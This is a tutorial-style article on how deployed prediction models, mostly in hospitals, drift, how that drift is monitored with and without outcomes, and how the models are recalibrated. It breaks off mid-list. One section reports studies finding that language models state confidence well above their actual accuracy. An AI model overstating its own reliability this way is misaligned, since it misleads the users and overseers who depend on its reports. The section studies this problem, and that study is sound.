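# Monitoring and updating deployed prediction models: human-managed recalibration and self-updating

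## How deployed predictions lose accuracy and how they are corrected

A prediction model uses known facts to estimate an outcome not yet known, such as whether a patient will die, a borrower will default, or a discharged patient will return to hospital within a month. Developers usually fit the model once, to records from a past period, and hospitals or banks then apply it to new cases for years. During that time patients get older, treatments improve and laboratories buy new equipment, so predictions that were accurate at the start can become wrong. Monitoring a model means comparing its predictions with what later happened, and updating it means changing it so that its predictions match outcomes again.

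Most of the evidence on how deployed predictions lose accuracy and how they are corrected comes from medicine. According to a data brief by ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy and 79% monitored it after introducing it. Fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models, according to ASTP, so some hospitals use models that nobody checks.

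Suppose a hospital scores every patient at discharge for the chance of an unplanned return within 30 days. It calculates the score from the patient's age, diagnoses, blood tests and number of admissions in the past year. A nurse calls everyone whose score is 20% or higher. Whether the patient returns is the outcome, which machine-learning researchers also call the label. The hospital learns the outcome 30 days after discharge at the earliest.

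### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 10% risk will have the event (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, *Calibration*, 2019). Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the event above those that do not. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), or c-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly picked patient who was readmitted had a higher score than a randomly picked patient who was not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Readmission is hard to predict, and *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* gives 0.65 to 0.75 as the typical range for such models. Suppose the invented hospital's model has an AUC of 0.72.

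A model can rank patients by risk well but get the level of risk wrong, or the reverse. Suppose the scores of 1,000 discharged patients add up to 120 expected returns, and 160 patients come back. If every score is too low in the same way, the patients' order is unchanged and the AUC is still 0.72, but the nurse misses people whose true risk has passed 20%. If the hospital instead gave everyone a score of 12%, and 12% came back, the average would be exactly right, but the score would be useless for choosing whom to telephone.

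The first of these failures is the common one in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how it affected EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over those years with no systematic decline, so anyone monitoring only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the problem.

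Miscalibration affects decisions that depend on a risk threshold. A validation study of two British models of cardiovascular risk, which Van Calster and colleagues cite, covered 2 million patients and found that the models ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, almost twice the 110 that QRISK2 would have selected.

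Statisticians check calibration at several levels of strictness. The least strict check compares the average prediction with the overall event rate. A stricter one uses the outcomes to estimate a calibration intercept and a calibration slope. The intercept should be 0, and a positive value means that the predictions are too low. The slope should be 1, and a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks put too high and low risks too low. A still stricter check plots a curve of observed frequency against predicted risk, for which a common suggestion is at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without. The invented hospital, with a 12% return rate, would need about 1,700 discharges to draw this curve. The strictest level requires perfect calibration for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian.

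### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in a model's inputs, in the outcome rate, or in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines all three formally.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but P(Y|X), the risk of a patient with given characteristics, does not. If the invented hospital opens a ward for the elderly, its average patient at discharge becomes older and sicker. A model that already predicted the risks of such patients correctly stays calibrated, and its average prediction rises with the average risk. But its predictions can be wrong if its training data included few such patients, or if the new patients differ in something it does not record. Inputs can also change sharply. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis model whose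 alerts rose by 43% in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, after which its users temporarily switched it off.

Label shift is a change in the outcome rate, P(Y), while the mix of characteristics stays the same among patients who have the event and among those who do not. Suppose a bad winter raises the hospital's return rate from 12% to about 17% without changing what kind of patient tends to return. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of returning are the overall odds multiplied by a factor that depends on that patient's characteristics. Only the overall odds have changed, so every patient's odds rise by the same factor, here about 1.47.

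Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, if the hospital starts a programme of home visits for heart failure, patients with that diagnosis, who used to return often, may now mostly stay at home. The model's weight for heart failure is then too large, so it overestimates these patients' risk and ranks them too high, which worsens both calibration and discrimination. A new laboratory method that gives higher readings for the same blood has a similar effect, because a given reading no longer indicates the same risk. The score can also cause concept shift if it prompts calls from the nurse that prevent some of the predicted returns.

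Drift usually combines more than one kind of change. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score to a 2015 survey of US high-school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated average risk in three of the four. They also split the change in the attempt rate into a part due to changes in the students' characteristics and a part due to changes in the relation between those characteristics and attempts. In three of the later surveys, one part raised the rate and the other lowered it.

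A change in the relations between predictors and outcome does not always do much harm. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, studied 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. For 22 of 48 patient characteristics, the association with death changed over time, but a model fitted to earlier years still ranked later patients well. It overpredicted deaths in the last period, but the relative weights of its predictors remained valid, which they call level drift as opposed to structural drift. Some models hardly drift at all. Ma and colleagues cite a study of about 13.1 million outpatient visits in which a suicide-risk model kept its discrimination and calibration, and rebuilding it every year brought no consistent gain.

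### The ladder of corrections

The available corrections form a ladder, from changing one number to starting again. The lowest two rungs are recalibration: adjusting a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies while keeping the rest of the model. Both work on log-odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, written logit(p), are the natural logarithm of that. The correction is

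logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

When the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, the predictions stay the same. Shifting the intercept means keeping b at 1 and estimating only a, which moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount. Adjusting the intercept and slope means estimating both, so that b can also narrow the spread of predictions that are too extreme or widen the spread of those that are too moderate. In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023) estimated these values with a logistic regression of the observed outcomes on the old model's log-odds.

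Suppose that 14% of the invented hospital's patients with a score of 10% come back. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20 and those of 14% are −1.82, so a is about 0.38. A patient with a score of 40% has log-odds of −0.41, and adding 0.38 gives −0.02, a probability of about 49%. A patient at 2% moves only to 2.9%. This is the same shift as in the bad winter, because multiplying the odds by 1.47 adds 0.38 to their logarithm. An intercept correction can therefore fully repair pure label shift.

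The calculation changed the predictions for the 40% patients based on the outcomes of the 10% patients. If the hospital finds that 40% of the 40% patients did come back, no single shift fits both groups. A slope of 0.79 with an intercept of −0.09 fits both, raising 10% to 14% and leaving 40% unchanged. It also lowers 70% to 64%, which the hospital would want to check against its outcomes before relying on it.

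Ogero and colleagues tested recalibration on a Malawian model of the risk that a child with pneumonia dies in hospital, using records from 20 Kenyan hospitals. Before recalibration, the calibration intercept was 0.81, so a child with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of nearly 11%. They recalibrated the model on children admitted from 2014 to 2018 and tested it on those admitted from 2019 to 2021. Recalibration removed most of the error, leaving an intercept of about 0.13 in the test. The later children were sicker, with 9.6% dying compared with 8.1% of the earlier group.

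Neither kind of recalibration changes the order of the patients, as long as b is positive, so neither can improve discrimination. To improve it, developers have to re-estimate the coefficients, the weights that the model gives to age, diagnosis and so on. Doing this on newer data is retraining. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* reports the coefficients of a model that predicts success in fertility treatment, both after recalibration and after re-estimation. One coefficient compares injecting a single sperm into the egg with ordinary IVF. It was 0.216 in the original model and did not change when only the intercept was adjusted. Adjusting the slope as well shrank every coefficient in the same proportion, which reduced this one to 0.161. Re-estimation changed it to −0.006, showing that the choice of technique made practically no difference in the new data,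 which a uniform adjustment could not have shown.

The next, more extensive update is to add predictors that the model lacked, as developers did when QRISK2 became QRISK3. The hypothetical hospital might add whether the patient lives alone. As a last resort, developers can build a new model, but this discards the information from earlier patients captured in the old one.

More extensive updates need more data because they estimate more parameters. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) studied a lung-transplant model in which updating the intercept meant estimating 1 number, updating the intercept and slope meant estimating 2, and full re-estimation meant estimating 15. With few recent outcomes, those 15 estimates can reflect as much noise as real change. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review of suicide-risk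 models, advises that when ranking is good but calibration is poor, simple recalibration often restores calibration about as well as more extensive methods.

### When the model changes, and who changes it

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) sets out five regimes for when to apply a correction. The regimes differ in what prompts a change.

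| Regime | What prompts a change | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Nothing; the model stays the same until people replace it | Many published models | Calibration can decay quickly |
| Ad hoc | Funding or opportunity | EuroSCORE, whose second version came after 13 years | Long delay between drift and response |
| Scheduled | The calendar | QRISK, updated yearly | Drift between updates; nobody knows the right interval |
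| Triggered by monitoring | Evidence that accuracy has fallen | The surgical models of Davis and colleagues | Needs a steady supply of outcomes, and some labour |
| Continuous | Each new outcome or batch of outcomes | Bayesian models that give older data less weight | Hard to validate; the same patient can get a different score on another day |

Davis and colleagues tested triggered correction on models that predict complications after surgery. They fitted the models to 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals and ran them on the following ten years of records, using software that monitored calibration and chose a correction whenever calibration worsened. The rate of unplanned readmission fell from 9.3% to 7.3% between 2013 and 2023. The software recalibrated the readmission model six times: twice in 2014, once each in 2017 and 2018, and twice in 2020. It corrected the model for deaths twice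 in the same period. A fixed yearly schedule would have changed each model ten times.

Continuous updating remains rare in health care, partly because it doesn't fit the usual way of testing a model. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if a model changes with every new patient, each version can be tested on only one new case before the next version replaces it. They conclude that the updating system has to be validated, rather than each model it produces.

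The timing of updates usually doesn't determine who authorizes them. In human-managed updating, named people decide when and how the model changes and approve each change. In self-updating, software changes the deployed model without a person approving each change. A yearly schedule can work either way, and so can an alarm, which may notify a committee or trigger the correction directly. Continuous updating more or less requires self-updating, since no committee can approve a new version after every patient discharge.

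How much to leave to the software then depends on two questions. The first is whether the system can judge its own accuracy. Self-monitoring means judging a model from its own outputs, or from the same error signal that drives its updates. This would appeal to the invented hospital, which must otherwise wait 30 days to learn whether today's scores were right. But on the day, a score of 10% looks the same whether the true risk is 10% or 14%. The second question is whether the software or the people responsible for the model should change it once its accuracy has fallen. The answer depends largely on the first, because software that corrects a model using a faulty measure of its error will build that fault into the next predictions.

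## What a model can tell about its own accuracy before outcomes arrive

The invented hospital learns 30 days after discharge whether a patient came back, and many organisations wait much longer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. A lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. A subscription service recognises a lost customer only after a period of inactivity. Some outcomes never arrive. A hospital that uses software to read X-rays cannot calculate in real time what share of diseased patients the software finds, according to a joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. The societies suggest comparing the software with the radiologist's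 final report instead.

A deployed model's inputs and predictions are available immediately and cost almost nothing to collect. Label-free monitoring uses them to judge the model without their outcomes, usually alongside older cases whose outcomes are known. The simplest methods check for changes in the data, and others estimate the model's accuracy.

### Tests for changes in the inputs

An input-drift test compares recent cases with a reference set from a period when the model worked well. Guan and colleagues formulate this as a test of the hypothesis that P(X), the distribution of inputs, is the same in both sets. Software calculates a distance between the two samples and raises an alarm if it exceeds a preset limit. The same test works on the model's outputs. The invented hospital could compare this month's ages, diagnoses and scores with last year's. The sepsis model whose alerts rose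 by 43% in the pandemic would probably have failed an output test within weeks.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. The X-rays came from before and after COVID-19 arrived, and a model checked each one for 14 conditions. One test used a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and compared the lists. Another compared the model's outputs, and a third combined the two. The combined test detected the first wave of COVID-19 patients, with some delay, while the model's average AUC hardly changed.

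Kore and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor inputs, because anyone tracking only the AUC would have missed an obvious change in the patients. But to a hospital that wants to know whether its model has become less accurate, the same alarm looks false. It may not have been entirely false, since an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for single conditions changed more.

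The tests were also more sensitive to some changes in the patient mix than to others. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined test, but patients aged 65 and over had to increase by 30%, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 images it never came close to significance. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays, and by then many of the outcomes will have arrived.

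Even a sensitive drift test gives a p-value or a distance, and neither can be converted into a loss of accuracy. Leest and colleagues note that drift measures correlate only weakly with loss of performance. A fault that blanks out a whole group of columns may do little harm if the model hardly uses them, while a short delay in updating one important input can do a lot of harm.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

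Other methods estimate the model's accuracy, which is the figure the hospital wants. Most of them start from the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. If the model must answer yes or no and picks the likelier outcome, a patient with a score of 10% gets the answer "will not return" with 90% confidence. The average-confidence method estimates accuracy as the mean confidence over the new cases. If the model is calibrated, this estimate is right on average, because 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

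The same reasoning gives an estimate for each type of error, as Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. Suppose 150 of the invented hospital's 1,000 patients score above the nurse's threshold of 20%, with an average score of 30%. About 45 of them should return, so about 105 of her calls will be false alarms. If the other 850 patients' scores add up to 75, she will miss about 75 returning patients. She will therefore reach an estimated 45 of 120 returning patients, or 37.5%.

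But the estimate of 120 returns is the sum of the scores, so it would still have been 120 in the earlier example, where 160 patients came back. The method relies on the scores being calibrated, and calibration is what most often fails.

A partial repair is to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on old cases and assume that it stays the same. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), which found that average confidence exceeded accuracy on shifted data, proposed this as the difference of confidences:

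estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

If a model was right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, and its average confidence then falls to 86%, its estimated accuracy is 81%.

The confidence-threshold method comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 labelled cases correctly. The developer sets a confidence cut-off that exactly 850 of those cases exceed. If 780 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases exceed the same cut-off, the model's estimated accuracy on them is 78%.

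The cut-off matches the total number of correct predictions but doesn't separate them from the wrong ones. Some of the 850 cases above it were predicted wrongly, and an equal number below it were predicted correctly. The estimate for the new cases is right only if these two numbers are equal there too, which nobody can check without the outcomes.

Developers can also estimate accuracy from disagreement between models. They train a second model on the same data with a different random start, and use the share of new cases on which the two models disagree as the estimated error. If the models disagree on 15% of cases, the estimated accuracy is 85%. This method doubles the amount of training. Also, because both models learned from the same records, they can agree on the same wrong answer if a new treatment has made those records out of date.

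### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model scores 1,000 people and the average score is 10%. In one scenario 100 of these people go on to have the event, and in another 200 do. Their recorded characteristics are the same in both scenarios, so the model's scores and confidences are the same too, as are the predictions of any second model. Every label-free monitor is calculated from these quantities, so it must give the same figure in both scenarios, although the model is well calibrated in the first and predicts half the true number of events in the second. Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help, because these can also look the same in both scenarios.

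Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even an analyst who knows exactly how inputs and outcomes went together in the old data, and how inputs are distributed in the new data, can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the shift determines the new P(Y|X). Anyone who knew the new P(Y|X) could also build the best possible predictor, so estimating a model's accuracy is in general as hard as building that predictor.

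The two common assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. An analyst who assumes covariate shift, and has old data on every kind of new patient, can use importance weighting, which gives more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones and calculates accuracy on the reweighted data. Label shift means that the mix of characteristics within each outcome group has not changed, so an analyst who assumes it can infer the new return rate from the new inputs.

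The expected number of returns can depend more on whether the hospital assumes covariate shift or label shift than on anything in the data. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 patients at the invented hospital returned last year. Of these 120, 60 had an earlier admission, as did 220 of the 880 who did not return. The return rate was therefore 21.4% for the 280 patients with an earlier admission and 8.3% for the other 720. This year, 300 of every 1,000 patients have an earlier admission. Under covariate shift, the two return rates stay the same, so the hospital should expect about 123 returns, almost the same as last year. Under label shift, half of the returning patients and a quarter of the others still have an earlier admission. The total can then reach 300 only if 20% of patients return, which means 200 returns, two-thirds more than last year.

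The hospital can check parts of these assumptions. It can look for kinds of patient who never appeared in the old records. If it records many characteristics, it can also test whether this year's patients look like some mixture of last year's returning and non-returning patients, as label shift requires. If no mixture fits, label shift is false. If one does fit, covariate shift fits equally well, because it allows any mix of the old kinds of patient. Only outcomes can show whether patients with given characteristics still return at the old rate. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a looser assumption, that the outcome rate shifts together with only a few of the inputs, and gives conditions under which accuracy is then identifiable. This assumption still restricts how outcomes may have changed.

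Leest and colleagues show what happens when an analyst picks the wrong assumption. Their model predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel, and it relies on each user's past activity. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a join has failed, so the software could not match users to their listening records and filled in zeros. They simulated each cause and a mixture of both, then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of predicted cancellations that are real with the share of real cancellations that the model predicts.

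Importance weighting assumes that the users changed. Optimal transport, as applied in the study, pairs each new case with an old one and uses the old case's outcome, which assumes that only how the data were recorded changed. The table gives the average error of the estimated F1 score.

| Cause of the fall in recorded activity | Assuming F1 has not changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
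|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when the change had the cause it assumes. When the change had the other cause, or a mixture of the two, the method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Engineers can partly determine the cause in this case, because data pipeline logs can record a failed join. Leest and colleagues use such records to reproduce the fault on old, labelled data and measure its effect there. However, logs do not record whether users with the same true activity have become more likely to cancel.

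### How large the errors are in practice

Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive test on tabular data in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. They trained models on 2015 US census data to predict outcomes such as income and employment, fitted the estimation methods on 2016 data, and estimated accuracy in 2017 and 2018 for batches of 2,000 people. The test covered 959 combinations of model and dataset. They divided each estimate's error by the amount that accuracy varies between batches by chance. On this scale, assuming no change would score about 0.8 if accuracy had been stable.

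Assuming no change scored 1.62. The confidence-threshold method scored 1.58, hardly better, and averaging confidence after calibrating it on the 2016 data scored 1.08. The researchers' own method, PAPE, scored 0.97. It trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and uses the result to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new. It then recalibrates the scores on the weighted old cases and averages the recalibrated confidences. On eight other datasets, including one on hospital readmission, PAPE scored 1.52 and assuming no change scored 2.11. These are real improvements, but PAPE assumes covariate shift. Białek and colleagues state that it will not work if P(Y|X) changes, and that it cannot handle cases outside the range of the old data.

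The threshold method did much better on the image and text benchmarks of Garg and colleagues, where its error was mostly a few percentage points. The exception was a set of tests whose photographs showed subtypes missing from the training data, as when a model trained to recognize dogs from some breeds is tested on others. In those tests, the error of the method's best version ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 percentage points, and the error of average confidence ranged from 21.6 to 29.9.

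Flühmann and colleagues trained models on each of three large public collections of chest X-rays to detect three conditions. They then estimated the models' accuracy on held-out images from the same collection and on images from the other two. The estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the same collection and about 5 points on the others. When they varied the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 5% to 95%, every estimation method failed systematically as the share moved away from the original 38%. This is a serious weakness, because a change in the outcome rate is one of the most common kinds of drift.

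The estimates also tend to overstate the model's accuracy. Flühmann and colleagues added white bars to training images so that the bars usually appeared with disease, then broke that link in the test images. The estimates fell as accuracy fell, but by less. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds the same tendency in methods based on average confidence. It attributes this to using the model's own predictions as the standard of comparison, because a shift that changes the predictions also changes the standard. The paper instead compares the outputs with the mix of true labels in the training data. That should help as long as the true mix has not changed much, which, again, only new outcomes can show.

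A model that is well calibrated on its original data can be badly calibrated on new patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of kidney disease using the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Recalibration brought this error to 0.000 on the original data. On patients from a different source, it exceeded 0.68 for every model, and the AUC fell from 1.00 to between 0.48 and 0.58, about as good as guessing. This was a stress test on a very different population, so the figures don't indicate how such models would perform in an ordinary clinic.

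Old outcomes are sometimes a poor standard for judging a model's accuracy. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used intensive-care records that include a laboratory result only if a clinician ordered the test. Patients with a result differ from those without one, so an estimate that corrects only for the changed mix of patients can still misstate how well the model will do.

### Language models' confidence in their own answers

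Users can ask a language model to rate its confidence that its answer is correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. If these ratings matched the share of correct answers, their average would measure accuracy without labels. Several studies in 2026 tested whether they match, using questions with known answers.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on question answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. No model declined to answer, even on questions it got wrong.

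Weaker models can overstate their accuracy by much more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gave ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark to models that answered only 16% to 29% of them correctly. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than the probability they had assigned to their answers internally, so it was less reliable than the internal probability. The gap varied from task to task, and some replies contained no confidence figure that software could extract.

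*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports more favourable results. It put 200 private questions to 15 models and graded them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Two models scored better than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, newer models were not always better than older ones, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence.

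Monitoring depends most on whether a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a set of questions with four levels of difficulty, defined by how many years an answer could be off and still count as correct. With a margin of 20 years, the models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. As the margin shrank, stated confidence fell less than accuracy, and the models went from underconfident to overconfident. A company that tracked average stated confidence would therefore underestimate the drop in accuracy as its users' questions became harder.

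Well-calibrated confidence can be useless for picking out wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which is right 80% of the time, and states 80% confidence for every answer, has a calibration error of zero. If the model's accuracy later drops to 60% and it still states 80% every time, its stated confidence won't reflect the drop.

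*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset. The method adjusts confidence scores to match this agreement, without using correct answers. A model that makes the same mistake every time will therefore get a high confidence score for it, just as two prediction models trained on the same outdated records can agree on the wrong outcome.

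Stated confidence may also leave out information that the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Reading that signal and steering the stated confidence to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Future models will therefore probably be able to report their confidence much better than current ones do. The two-worlds argument still applies, because an internal signal depends on the input and the model, and both can stay the same while the correct answer changes.

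### Using the signal as an early warning

A monitor that doesn't measure accuracy can still be useful if people treat its alarms as a reason to investigate. Where outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain, Kore and colleagues recommend that hospitals pay for expert labels only after the inputs have drifted. The radiology societies suggest that hospitals record the characteristics of their images when they accept a model, and re-evaluate it when those characteristics change. The method in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks gradual drift without labels and uses an estimate of its own uncertainty to choose the cases for which people should collect true outcomes.

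In this role, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary check. Mistakes do more harm if the hospital uses the label-free estimate instead of the check, or lets software adjust the scores to match the estimate. If a bad winter raised returns from 12% to 17%, an estimate that assumes covariate shift could stay near 12%, and the software would leave the scores too low.

The absence of a drift alarm is weak evidence that the model is still accurate. When the invented hospital starts home visits for heart failure, the patients leaving the wards and their scores stay the same, but many of the predicted returns to the hospital no longer happen. Tests on the model's inputs or outputs won't detect this change. The hospital can use a drift alarm as a reason to check outcomes earlier, but it shouldn't postpone a check because no alarm has gone off.

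## Collecting outcomes that the predictions have not altered

Outcome data can also make monitoring results misleading, because some outcomes are recorded late, some are never recorded, and some would have been different if nobody had seen the model's score.

### Late outcomes

The invented hospital learns of a return on the day it happens, but it can't be sure that a patient has stayed at home until 30 days have passed. Suppose 12% of patients return, at a steady rate over the 30 days. Of the patients discharged in the past 30 days, only about 6% will have returned. Counting the rest as non-returns will make an accurate model appear to predict twice as many returns as occur. Leaving out patients whose outcome is still open produces an even larger error, because the only settled outcomes in this group are returns.

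The hospital can avoid both errors by waiting the full 30 days for every patient, including those who have already come back. Its newest usable case is then a month old. Lenders wait longer: the one in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) counts a loan as bad after at least three consecutive months of missed payments, so it takes three months to identify even a borrower who never pays anything. Returns within 7 days, or first missed payments, would give an earlier signal, but one that is reliable only while their relation to the full outcome stays the same.

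### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender sees repayment only on the loans it grants. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain. The lender accepted 39,579, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random, including people it would normally have refused. The share of loans that went bad was 39% among the accepted loans and 66% among the random ones.

Selection can't explain all of this gap. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the default rate among accepted and rejected applicants together would have been about 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in when the lender made the loans. Still, a lender that checked its model only on accepted loans would know very little about the people it turns away, and Kozodoi and colleagues warn that such a check overstates the model's accuracy.

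A lender that decides only from recorded facts can correct for the selection with importance weighting, except for kinds of applicant it never accepts. Weighting also fails when staff use facts missing from the data, for instance by refusing an applicant whom the model scored as safe but who has a court judgment for debt. Kozodoi and colleagues propose giving each rejected applicant a random outcome, drawn using the default probability from an earlier score. They then calculate accuracy on all applicants and average it over many draws. Their results suggest that using this method to set acceptance rates could raise profit by about 8%. But the missing outcomes still come from a model, so any error in the old scores for rejected applicants carries over into the estimate.

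Lenders can collect real outcomes by approving some applicants at random. Few do so because, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out, it means lending money to high-risk applicants.

### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

In medicine the outcome is usually visible, but the prediction may have changed it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give the example of TREWS, which warns hospital clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. TREWS estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care with no additional treatment. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner, and studies found fewer deaths and organ failures. When antibiotics prevent septic shock that TREWS correctly predicted, the record shows an alert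 and no shock, as it would after a false alarm.

The same happens with the invented hospital's telephone calls. Of the 150 patients above the nurse's threshold, 45 (30%) would be expected to return without a call. If her calls prevent a third of these returns, only 30 patients (20%) come back, and the model seems to overestimate risk although its scores were right. Suppose these patients then become sicker, and 45% would return without a call. The calls again prevent a third of the returns, so about 45 patients come back, as the model predicted. The monitor shows perfect calibration, but the scores are now much too low.

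Predictions can also bring about the outcome they predict. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, mention lenders who charge risky borrowers more, which makes default more likely, and patients who receive palliative instead of curative care because a model predicts they will die. A prediction that was wrong when it was made then looks right afterwards. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm a group of patients through such predictions and still discriminate well after deployment.

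### Which risk the monitor measures

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes f(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x has the event when no score is in use, from g(x), the probability when staff use the score to guide their decisions. For the 150 high scorers in the first example, f averages 30% and g averages 20%. Once a hospital scores everyone, it observes only g. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) calls f a counterfactual at that point, and collecting more outcomes will not reveal it.

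Both quantities have their uses. The nurse needs f, because she wants to know who will return if she does nothing. A manager planning next month's beds needs g. A report that the model predicted 30% and the hospital observed 20% therefore means nothing until it states which risk the score should estimate. If the score should estimate f, the gap may simply be the effect of the calls. Good calibration after deployment isn't necessarily good news either. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing, so it was useless for making decisions. (In the example of the sicker patients, calibration stayed good only because two changes cancelled out.)

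Risk under usual care also differs from risk without treatment. Clinicians gave antibiotics for sepsis long before TREWS, so usual care includes many treated patients. At the invented hospital, the two risks are the same because nobody phoned patients before staff began using the score.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

The easiest remedy is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment, because the score can't have altered their outcomes by prompting it. But clinicians mostly treat patients with high scores, so the untreated are mostly low-risk. The model's AUC or error rate among them can change whenever clinicians treat more or fewer people, even if the model is as accurate as before.

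In their 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration at each level of predicted risk. Among untreated patients with a score of 25%, for example, has the share who have the event changed? They prove that this gives valid results under either of two assumptions:

- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same score, and the same values of any other recorded factors the monitor uses, those whom clinicians treat would have had the same risk without treatment as those they leave untreated. This fails if the nurse, choosing between two patients with equal scores, telephones the one who looks frail.
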